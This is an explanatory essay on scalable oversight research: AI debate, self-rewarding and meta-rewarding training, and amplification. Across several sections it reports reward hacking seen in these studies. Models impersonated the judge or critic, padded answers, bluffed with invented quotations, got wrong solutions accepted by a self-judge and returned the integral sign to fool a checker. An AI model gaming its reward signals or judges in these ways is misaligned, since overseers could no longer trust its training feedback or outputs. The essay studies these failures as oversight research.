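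An honest debater can lose because the debate is too short, even when both sides know everything. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate mathematically. Each argument reveals one feature of the world, and the judge updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the answer depends on, the truth wins. Shorter debates can go badly wrong. Suppose the question is whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads, and each debater may reveal one coin. After seeing any two coins, the judge still considers odd and even equally likely. Kovařík and Carey point out that a losing debater also has an incentive to confuse the judge or stall.

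Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could win by admitting ignorance. Alice could argue that the question is impossible to settle within the limit, and Bob could defeat her by settling it. But if judges accept Alice's argument too easily, debate stops producing answers. People may also lose track of a hundred-statement debate if they can follow only three statements at a time, even if every step is sound.

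### A judge outside the contest

Debate training changes what the debaters say but holds the judge fixed, so their wins and losses don't affect how the judge decides the next case. Kovařík and Carey build this into their model by treating the judge as a parameter that sets the rules and payoffs, not as a player.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper has the same design. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It reached 59.4% accuracy, and they used it as the judge without further training. Two search programs had access to the full image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine wrong digits won. When the dishonest side could change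 its claim during the game, the honest side won on 74.4%.

The researchers warned against training the judge and debaters together in such a test. Doing so would assume that the trainer knows the truth during the game, but debate is meant for cases where the trainer doesn't.

To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a reward model judge most debates while people check that it agrees with them. This model learns from people, not from its own past verdicts. In the 2023 protocols, the debaters may predict what a person would say, but the judge consults real human raters. In both designs, the standard for judging comes from outside the debaters, so changing their weights doesn't change the verdict on a given transcript.

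### Training with a critic

A fixed judge can still be easy to fool. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge.

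In the ordinary version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. Alice and Bob were the same model with different prompts, and it was trained on both roles. If six of the judge's eight votes on a solution went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

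Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob in about 90% of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate's peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

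Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might learn honesty, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by playing versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other, and found no clear sign of them.

But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Although one of his prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, he conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy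 rose while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

Other results show how much debate depends on the opponent. Critics that weren't trained alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. Without a critic, showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting Alice answer his critique brought her accuracy almost back to its level in debate with the normal judge.

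### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied single verdicts without any training. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

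| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

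The last two differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. Because these two differences occurred together, five pairs can't show which matters more, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are.

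Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed. So being better at checking isn't enough to make a model a useful critic; it also has to know something the judge doesn't.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped, but they were training the debaters against a deliberately weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues say their own results don't show whether rebuttals help in training.

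### Human judges and model judges

People may make better use of a debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an obscure scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Those in the main debate condition read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

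Among model judges with no implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance.

The comparison is less favourable to people than the paper's title suggests. Guessing would score 50%. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also finished well ahead of the people, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds.

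Human judges also respond to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue about who committed the crime in short detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They applied it equally to the right and wrong sides, so it did not favour the truth.

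The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The data also couldn't establish an effect for any single technique. In a real debate both sides could use the same tricks, so some of the effect might cancel out. But training rewards whatever wins, so debaters would have a reason to find the tricks that work best on their judge.

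### One model in all three roles

Even if Alice, Bob and the judge are all the same model and training updates them together, Bob still gains when Alice loses, so he has a reason to look for flaws. Narrowing the debate to a single claim can also still help. A model that can't count the primes below a billion can tell that 15 isn't prime, so its verdict on the last disputed claim may be more reliable than its verdict on the opening answer.

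The critic's advantage mostly disappears when critic and judge share the same weights, because one can then have information the other lacks only through a different prompt or more time to reason. Carro and colleagues report that 2024 experiments led by Kenton found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

Extra copies of the judge may not help either. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of three. Outvoted copies gave up correct answers 26% of the time but wrong answers only 18%. In groups of different models, outvoted models gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

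Training the judge on its own verdicts can also amplify its biases. Suppose it slightly favours longer statements. A frozen judge keeps the same bias, and designers can limit it by capping the word count, as Kenton and colleagues did. A judge trained on its own verdicts favours length more each time the longer side wins. Both debaters then write more, and winning no longer depends on who is right. In the extreme case, the judge picks Alice every time, and neither the debaters nor the judge have anything left to learn, as with the model that answers 7 to everything.

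Bob can't correct this, because his objections count only when the judge accepts them. Lying could be harder than refuting a lie when training starts but not later, because the difficulty depends on the judge. None of the 2026 experiments updated the judge, so they don't show how quickly this would change.

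## Self-judging training: the model as its own overseer

The debate experiments kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with every round, because they thought a frozen reward model trained on human preferences could not supply "superhuman feedback". Since a model grades by following an instruction, they hoped that improving at following instructions would also make it better at grading.

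### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples. One set contained human-written answers to ordinary requests, and the other showed how to grade an answer. They called the result $M_1$. A round of self-judging then has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes a new prompt after reading eight example prompts.
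2. $M_1$ writes four different answers to it.
3. $M_1$ grades each answer out of 5 three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains $M_1$ on these pairs, which produces $M_2$.

$M_2$ then generates and grades its own answers, and training on the resulting pairs produces $M_3$. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

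Suppose the prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the model gives its four answers average scores of 4, 4.33, 3.33 and 4.67. Training then makes the fourth answer more likely and the third less likely, and doesn't use the other two, all without a gardener seeing any of them.

The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these criteria is explicitly about whether the answer is true, although a false answer should lose the expertise point if the model notices the mistake.

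The losing answers were essential. Yuan and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only answers that it had given a perfect 5. With 11,254 of these added to the training data, the model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Imitation was enough in the 2018 amplification experiments because the model was copying answers from a stronger system, whereas here it was copying its own.

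### What the loop achieved

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. $M_1$ won 9.94% of the comparisons, $M_2$ won 15.38% and $M_3$ won 20.44%. The paper counts these as three iterations, but $M_1$ was trained only on the starting examples, so the rise from $M_1$ to $M_3$ took two rounds of self-judging. At the time, $M_3$ scored higher than Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4.

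Direct comparisons on 256 other prompts showed similar progress. GPT-4 was again the grader, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Newer model wins | Older model wins |
|---|---|---|
| $M_2$ against $M_1$ | 55.5% | 11.7% |
| $M_3$ against $M_2$ | 47.7% | 12.5% |
| $M_3$ against the baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% |

The baseline is the same Llama model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and each successive model beat the baseline by a wider margin than the one before.

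The method brought no improvement on AlpacaEval's questions in mathematics and logical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% for $M_1$ to 57.7% for $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, but they also noted that their starting prompts contained few reasoning problems. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. More reasoning prompts would fix a shortage of practice, but they might not help if the model, as judge, can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

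$M_3$'s answers were also 2.3 times as long as $M_1$'s. Graders tend to favour long answers, so some of the measured improvement may be due to padding.

### How well the model judged

Yuan and colleagues measured the judge by comparing its scores with human rankings of answers that they had kept out of training.

| Model | What its training added | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Whole ranking correct |
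|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | 65.1% | 10.1% |
| $M_1$ | Grading examples | 78.7% | 13.1% |
| $M_2$ | Pairs graded by $M_1$ | 80.4% | 14.3% |
| $M_3$ | Pairs graded by $M_2$ | 81.7% | 14.3% |

The judge improved during self-judging without further examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model got better at following instructions in general. But of the 16.6 points gained in pairwise agreement, 13.6 came from the grading examples, which relied on human rankings, and only 3.0 came from self-judging. The test set had only 541 examples, so a gain of one or two points per round could be partly chance. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in practice.

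They also ran the loop without the grading examples. The model often failed to give its score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. Answers with equal scores can't form a pair, so the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The resulting models still beat the baseline but did much worse than $M_2$ and $M_3$.

### What came from outside the model

Self-judging replaced human preference labels in this experiment, but people and other models still contributed in several ways.

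| Outside input | Source | Effect on the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 prompts with answers | People, through the Open Assistant dataset | Direct: $M_1$ learns to imitate the answers |
| 1,630 grading examples | The baseline model, filtered by human rankings | Direct: $M_1$ learns to grade from them |
| The grading prompt | The researchers | Direct: it sets the criteria for every score |
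| New prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model | Indirect: they determine what $M_1$ and $M_2$ practise |
| Early stopping | Claude 2 | Indirect: it determines which version of the weights to keep |
| Final grading | GPT-4 and the researchers | None |

Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written assessments, so the baseline model wrote the assessments and scores for the grading examples. The researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

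Human rankings also influenced the grading prompt. The researchers first tried a multiple-choice version. The baseline agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs with that version and 65.1% with the final one.

In the self-judging rounds, the model chose the winner of every preference pair. Human judgment still affected those choices through $M_1$'s weights and the criteria. But nobody corrected the choices, so if $M_1$ preferred a wrong answer, training made that answer more likely.

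The prompts from Llama 2-Chat are probably the easiest input to replace. The researchers gave 30 sets of examples to $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and each model could use all of them to write new prompts.

Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers to 253 prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. Its verdict on a given answer didn't depend on the model's weights, so it was an external check. It never labelled a preference pair, but it could detect when training had started to make the answers worse. The founding experiment in self-judging was therefore not a closed loop, and its results can't show how the model would have developed without Claude 2.

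GPT-4's grades affected only the reported results, but they make those results harder to interpret because GPT-4 may share some of the trained judge's preferences. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses a stricter design with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policy grades four of its own answers, and each training pair consists of an answer it accepted and one it rejected. The researchers measure correctness separately and never show the answer key to a judge or use it in training.

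### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained the model to write better answers and hoped that its judging would improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this is a weakness, because if the judge stays the same while the policy improves, progress may stop or the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its method therefore adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model assesses its own judgments.

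They used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and first fine-tuned it on the grading examples from the 2024 self-rewarding experiment. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times, or about 385,000 grades per round.

Averaging that many grades helps because single grades are noisy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) illustrates the gain on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% with one verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. DeepSeek used majority voting to give the model feedback on open-ended questions.

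To train the judge, the Meta-Rewarding researchers picked, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 grades varied most. Suppose an answer about basil gets a 5 in one assessment and a 3 in another. The meta-judge reads both and picks the one that applies the grading criteria more accurately. After many such comparisons, the best and worst assessments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on it just as it does on pairs of answers.

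The researchers also tried to stop answers from getting longer. In the last round, if the best answer to a prompt scored 5 and the worst scored 3, they treated all answers scoring 4.2 or more as equally good and picked the shortest as the winner. The loser was the longest answer scoring 3.8 or less.

On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-judging without the meta-judge, but with the same control on length, reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with overlapping confidence intervals. Performance on mathematics again improved only slightly.

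When the researchers replaced the self-judge with an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, the win rate after the first round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, even though Starling has over four times as many parameters. They suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

The meta-judge soon developed strong biases. It preferred the assessment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were tied, it chose the assessment shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The last two rounds trained the model only to answer, not to judge.

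The judge's gains in agreement with human rankings did not last either. Agreement was 63.2% before the first round, fell to 57.7%, rose to 66.6% after the second round, and ended at 63.0%. The researchers think the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. On answers by the original Llama model, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for the judge trained without a meta-judge, but the test had only 170 pairs. On pairs that each judge had selected, the two were almost equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

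Adding a meta-judge improved the answers more clearly than it improved the judge. Nobody trained the meta-judge directly, but it shares its weights with the policy and the judge, so training them changed it too.

### Two reward signals in one model

A model trained with DPO contains two measures of an answer's quality. One is the grade it gives when prompted to judge, and the other is DPO's implied reward, which reflects how much more probable training has made the answer. If self-judging works as intended, the two should mostly agree, because the implied reward comes from training on the grades.

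Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two signals disagreed about as often as expected by chance. They repeated the self-rewarding procedure with Mistral-7B, a smaller open model. After one round, the signals disagreed on 50.0% of the pairs the model had just trained on and 49.5% of new pairs. After three rounds, the figures were 48.3% and 52.5%.

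Zhou and colleagues say that the implied reward usually stays close to the labels used in training. Disagreement on old pairs therefore mostly means that the current judge rejects the previous round's verdicts. They suggest that the judge may have improved and corrected its old verdicts, or that it may never have been reliable. The second explanation fits their other results better. On the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, the Mistral-7B judge was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An instruction-tuned version reached about 60%.

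They also tested whether self-judging improves answers or only lengthens them. With the stronger version of Mistral, the uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, about as large a gain as in the original experiment, but the answers became almost twice as long. After correction for length, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%. The original results with Llama 2 70B were not corrected for length, so those gains may also have come from longer answers, though a larger model may be a better judge.

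Zhou and colleagues address this by training the two signals to agree and learning only from pairs on which they do. This raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% but hardly changed its accuracy on GSM8K. Ordinary self-judging left the win rate at 10.7%, and an external reward model raised it to 15.9%. Because both signals come from the same weights, they can agree on a wrong answer. On RewardBench, though, they were right more often when they agreed than either was alone.

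### What counts as self-judging

Researchers call several kinds of training "self-rewarding", and not all of them involve self-judging. In self-judging, the policy uses its current weights to assess its own answers, and this assessment determines the verdict.

| Source of the reward | Can training the policy change the verdict on a fixed answer? | Does a model assess the answer? | Self-judging? |
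|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy, prompted to judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | No | Yes | No |
| A different model | No | Yes | No |
| The policy's confidence | Yes | No | No |
| A majority vote among the policy's answers | Yes | No | No |

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) tests a method adapted from Yuan and colleagues in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B judges the answers of the copy in training. The two start out identical, but only the copy in training changes, so the judge can't improve or drift towards whatever that copy has started to write. The judge therefore counts as an external anchor, although a weak one, because it has no information beyond what the starting model had.

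The original self-rewarding procedure also keeps the judge fixed within each round. $M_1$ grades a whole batch of answers before DPO starts, and $M_2$ becomes the judge only in the next round. Zhou and colleagues' method instead uses the latest weights as the judge at every training step. Both methods are self-judging because the judge changes with the policy, but mistakes can feed back into the judge sooner in Zhou and colleagues' method.

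Using a different model as the judge may give similar results in practice. *Grad2Reward* (2026) compares judges for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on four benchmarks, including medical and scientific questions. Using the policy as its own judge gave results close to those from other judges with up to 30 billion parameters. Even so, the judge's mistakes can change during training only if the judge is the policy itself. Constitutional AI also falls outside self-judging, because it uses AI feedback to train a separate reward model that then stays fixed.

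Rewards based on confidence involve no assessment at all. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes them from rewards based on agreement, such as a majority vote, which favours whichever answer the policy gives most often. In one version described by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $q$ is its log-probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$:

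$$r(q, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q).$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. The wrong answer's reward is $\log 0.6 \approx -0.5$ and the right answer's is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, so training favours the wrong answer. A majority vote would usually favour the wrong answer too. A self-judge that reads both answers might still recognise the right one.

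*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for "self-rewarding" training. It calls its reward a form of LLM-as-a-judge, but defines that reward as the answer's log-probability under the current policy. The guarantees therefore apply to training a model on its own confidence, and extending them to a model that reads and grades its answers would require a further argument.

A model can also judge itself while another signal corrects it. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents on multi-step tasks such as online shopping. The main reward depends on the task's outcome, and the agent's judgments of its own steps add a small extra reward. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgments, measured against GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. The outcome reward may explain why this judge improved so much more than the one in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, but the tasks and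 models also differed.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains a single model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for grading them. As evaluator, the model earns a reward for choosing criteria that give consistent results across reports. This gives the judge its own training signal, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

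## Is self-judging what remains when amplification loses its parts?

Amplification, debate and self-judging are all loops that use the current model inside a larger procedure and train the next model on the result. If $O$ stands for the oversight step, which turns the current model into a training signal, all three have the form

$$X_{t+1} = \operatorname{Distill}(O(X_t)).$$

They differ in $O$ and in how the next model learns from it.

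| Procedure | What $O$ does with a question | How the next model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person splits the question, copies of $X$ answer the parts, and the person combines the answers | It imitates the combined answer |
| Debate | Two copies of $X$ argue, and an outside judge picks the winner | It earns a reward for winning |
| Self-judging | $X$ writes several answers and scores them, and a fixed rule picks the best and worst | It makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely |

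For amplification, $O(X)$ is $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$. For self-judging, suppose $X$ writes answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ and gives each one a score $s_X(q, a_i)$. The winner is the answer with the highest score:

$$O(X)(q) = \arg\max_{a_i}\, s_X(q, a_i).$$

$X$ supplies both the answers and the scores, whereas the expression for amplification also contains $H$.

Amplification's overseer writes answers, whereas a self-judge scores them. This difference disappears in what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, where the model learns to maximise the approval of a person assisted by the model. If the person is removed, the model learns to maximise its own approval, which is self-judging.

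Hubinger also points out that, over many rounds of approval-based amplification, each model is trained to get the approval of a person who consults the previous model. Removing the people leaves a chain of models, each trained to score well with its predecessor. The 2024 self-rewarding experiment had this structure, with $M_3$ learning from $M_2$'s grades and $M_2$ from $M_1$'s.

### The argument in five steps

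The case for calling self-judging degenerate amplification runs as follows:

1. Both loops distil a composite made from copies of the current model.
2. Self-judging has no coordinator from outside the model.
3. Self-judging doesn't split the task.
4. The coordinator and the splitting gave amplification its point.
5. Self-judging is therefore a degenerate case of amplification.

Self-judging has enough copies of the model, but several of them answer the same question and several more grade those answers, whereas amplification gives its copies different questions. In the self-rewarding experiment, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each one three times, which makes 16 calls. The Meta-Rewarding experiment used 84 calls, for seven answers with 11 grades each. The 2018 amplification experiments called $X$ at most ten times per question.

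"Distil" fits less closely. Literally, it would mean training the model to imitate the answers it scored highest. Yuan and colleagues got no improvement that way and had to train on losing answers as well. So the version of self-judging that most resembles amplification failed, at least in that experiment.

Part of the coordinator also remains, because people write the grading prompt. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is $(7 \times 3) - 2$. A frozen copy of the same model judged the solutions, using one of four grading prompts. With three of the prompts, the trained model found ways to get wrong solutions accepted. With the most explicit prompt,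 it improved by about 20%, much as it did with a rule-based checker.

A grading prompt can also split up the evaluation, as the one in the self-rewarding experiment did by awarding points for five separate criteria. But the prompt is fixed, whereas a coordinator can respond to what the copies write. For example, a person who notices that the answers are getting longer can start asking what the extra paragraphs add.

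### Removing one part at a time

A procedure can lose its coordinator and still split the task, or keep its coordinator and leave the task whole.

| | Task left whole | Task split |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside coordinator** | Ordinary imitation of an expert | Amplification |
| **No outside coordinator** | Self-judging | A model that splits its own tasks, with LADDER as a rough example |

Without splitting, amplification becomes ordinary imitation, in which $H$ answers alone and $X$ copies the answer. Amplification also starts this way. $H$ still sets the standard of correctness, but $X$ can't learn answers that $H$ couldn't have given alone. If $H$ grades answers instead of writing them, the result is ordinary training on human feedback. Self-judging is therefore one change away from human feedback and two from amplification.

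A model that splits its own tasks may be able to build answers that nobody could have written for it, but it also decides how to split the questions and what counts as a good combination of the parts.

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, describe a system that comes close to this. The model takes a problem it can't solve, writes easier variants of it, then writes easier variants of those, and trains on all of them by reinforcement learning. They tested it on indefinite integrals, where the task is to find a function whose derivative is the given expression. One chain of variants was

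$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx.$$

The chain shows that the model judges difficulty only roughly. The denominator of the first expression is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the fraction reduces to $1/(x^2+1)$. The original problem is therefore the same as the third and easier than the second, which was meant to simplify it. Simonds and Yoshiyama report that many variants were harder than the problems they came from, and that about 8% were effectively unsolvable.

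The training still worked. The researchers started with ten problems and had the model write about 500 variants of each. On 100 test problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, rose from 1% to 82%. It started low because the researchers had deliberately chosen problems the model couldn't solve. When they trained it on the ten original problems alone, accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

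They attribute the success to the gradual rise in difficulty. But the run with variants also had about 500 times as many problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of easier problems from that of more problems.

LADDER differs from the lower-right cell of the table in two ways. First, its variants are practice problems, not subquestions. The result $\int 1/x^2\,dx = -1/x$, for example, can't be combined with anything to get the original integral, $\arctan x$. Second, a program, not the model, grades the answers. It compares each answer with a numerical calculation at five random points and rewards the model if they agree to within 1%. Early versions of the model got past the program by returning the integral sign itself, so the researchers added filters to reject such answers.

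In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and colleagues replaced the numerical program with a model. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on LADDER's variants, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and reached 43% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee. They report this as an 8% improvement, or fewer than two extra correct answers on a 20-question exam. Progress then stopped, and they say this was probably because the judge stayed the same.

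A stronger policy, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1 model, allows a closer comparison between the two kinds of checker. It started at 50% on the same exam and reached 73% with the numerical program as the checker and 67% with GPT-4o as the judge, a difference of about one question. The researchers ended the GPT-4o run while its score was still rising, to save money.

So replacing the program with a model judge did little harm to the results on integrals. But integrals are unusually well suited to a judge, because anyone who knows the rules of calculus can check one by differentiating it, even though finding it can take ingenuity.

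### The permutation task with a self-judge

Checking is harder in the permutation task from the amplification experiments. Suppose that $X$ has learned squares but still guesses at fourth powers. Asked for $\sigma^4(1)$, it writes four answers, perhaps 12, 40, 4 and 57. The right answer is 4, but if $X$ can't tell the four apart as a judge, its scores are unrelated to which one is right. Over many such questions, the answer it scores highest is correct one time in 64 (1.6%), as often as a single guess.

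More samples don't help if the judge can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. A thousand guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, but only about one in 64 would be right, and the judge would choose a right one no more often than that.

If the judge always recognised the right answer, four guesses would be enough to make progress, because at least one of them is right with probability

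$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^4 \approx 6.1\%.$$

If $X$ gave the right answer after each round as often as the judge had just picked it, its accuracy would change as follows.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the answers apart | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Always recognises the right answer | 1.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% | 63.5% | 98.2% |

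If $X$ computed squares with 98% accuracy, amplification would reach about 96% accuracy in a single round, because $H$ builds the answer from two squares instead of waiting for $X$ to guess it. Self-judging can also reach that accuracy, but only if the judge already has information the policy lacks.

To check whether $\sigma^4(1)$ is 4, the judge has to work out $\sigma^4(1)$, which is the original question, so judging is no easier than answering. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discuss cases like this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks, but not for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Their remedy is to ask for an explanation along with the answer.

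In the permutation task, $X$ could write out the path $1 \to 5 \to 2 \to 7 \to 4$, and the judge could check each arrow against the definition of $\sigma$. Self-judging might then work. But the written path splits the question into four smaller ones, and the definition of $\sigma$ serves the same purpose as primitive questions in amplification. $X$ would also need to know the single steps already, since by guessing it would get all four right only about once in 17 million attempts.

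### Does choosing the best of several answers count?

A defender of self-judging can reply that amplification requires little, since Christiano and colleagues say that the copies' collaboration "just needs to help *at all*". If a model writes four answers and the one it picks as best is usually better than a single answer, the copies have outperformed one copy.

This is a good reply when the model's picks are better, as they are on many tasks, but it depends on who decides what "better" means. $H$ sets the standard in amplification, while in self-judging the standard is the model's own scores, and by that standard choosing the best of four can never fail. In the earlier basil example, the four scores average 4.08 and the winner's is 4.67, so the model appears to gain 0.59 points, but it would appear to gain just as much if those scores had been assigned at random.

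Whether self-judging meets the minimal condition therefore has to be tested, using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model. The condition can hold for basil but not for permutations, or in the first round but not the fourth. Amplification can also fail if $H$ splits questions badly, but that failure comes from $H$'s method, which training doesn't change.

### Letting the model take over the coordinator's job

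Christiano and colleagues themselves hand some of $H$'s work to models. A trained stand-in, $H'$, answers most of the questions. They suggest that $X$, once very capable, might also choose the subquestions and help weigh the answers. In their experiments, $H$ was a short program rather than a person. If models can do so much of the coordinating, it may seem arbitrary to say that amplification ends when models do all of it.

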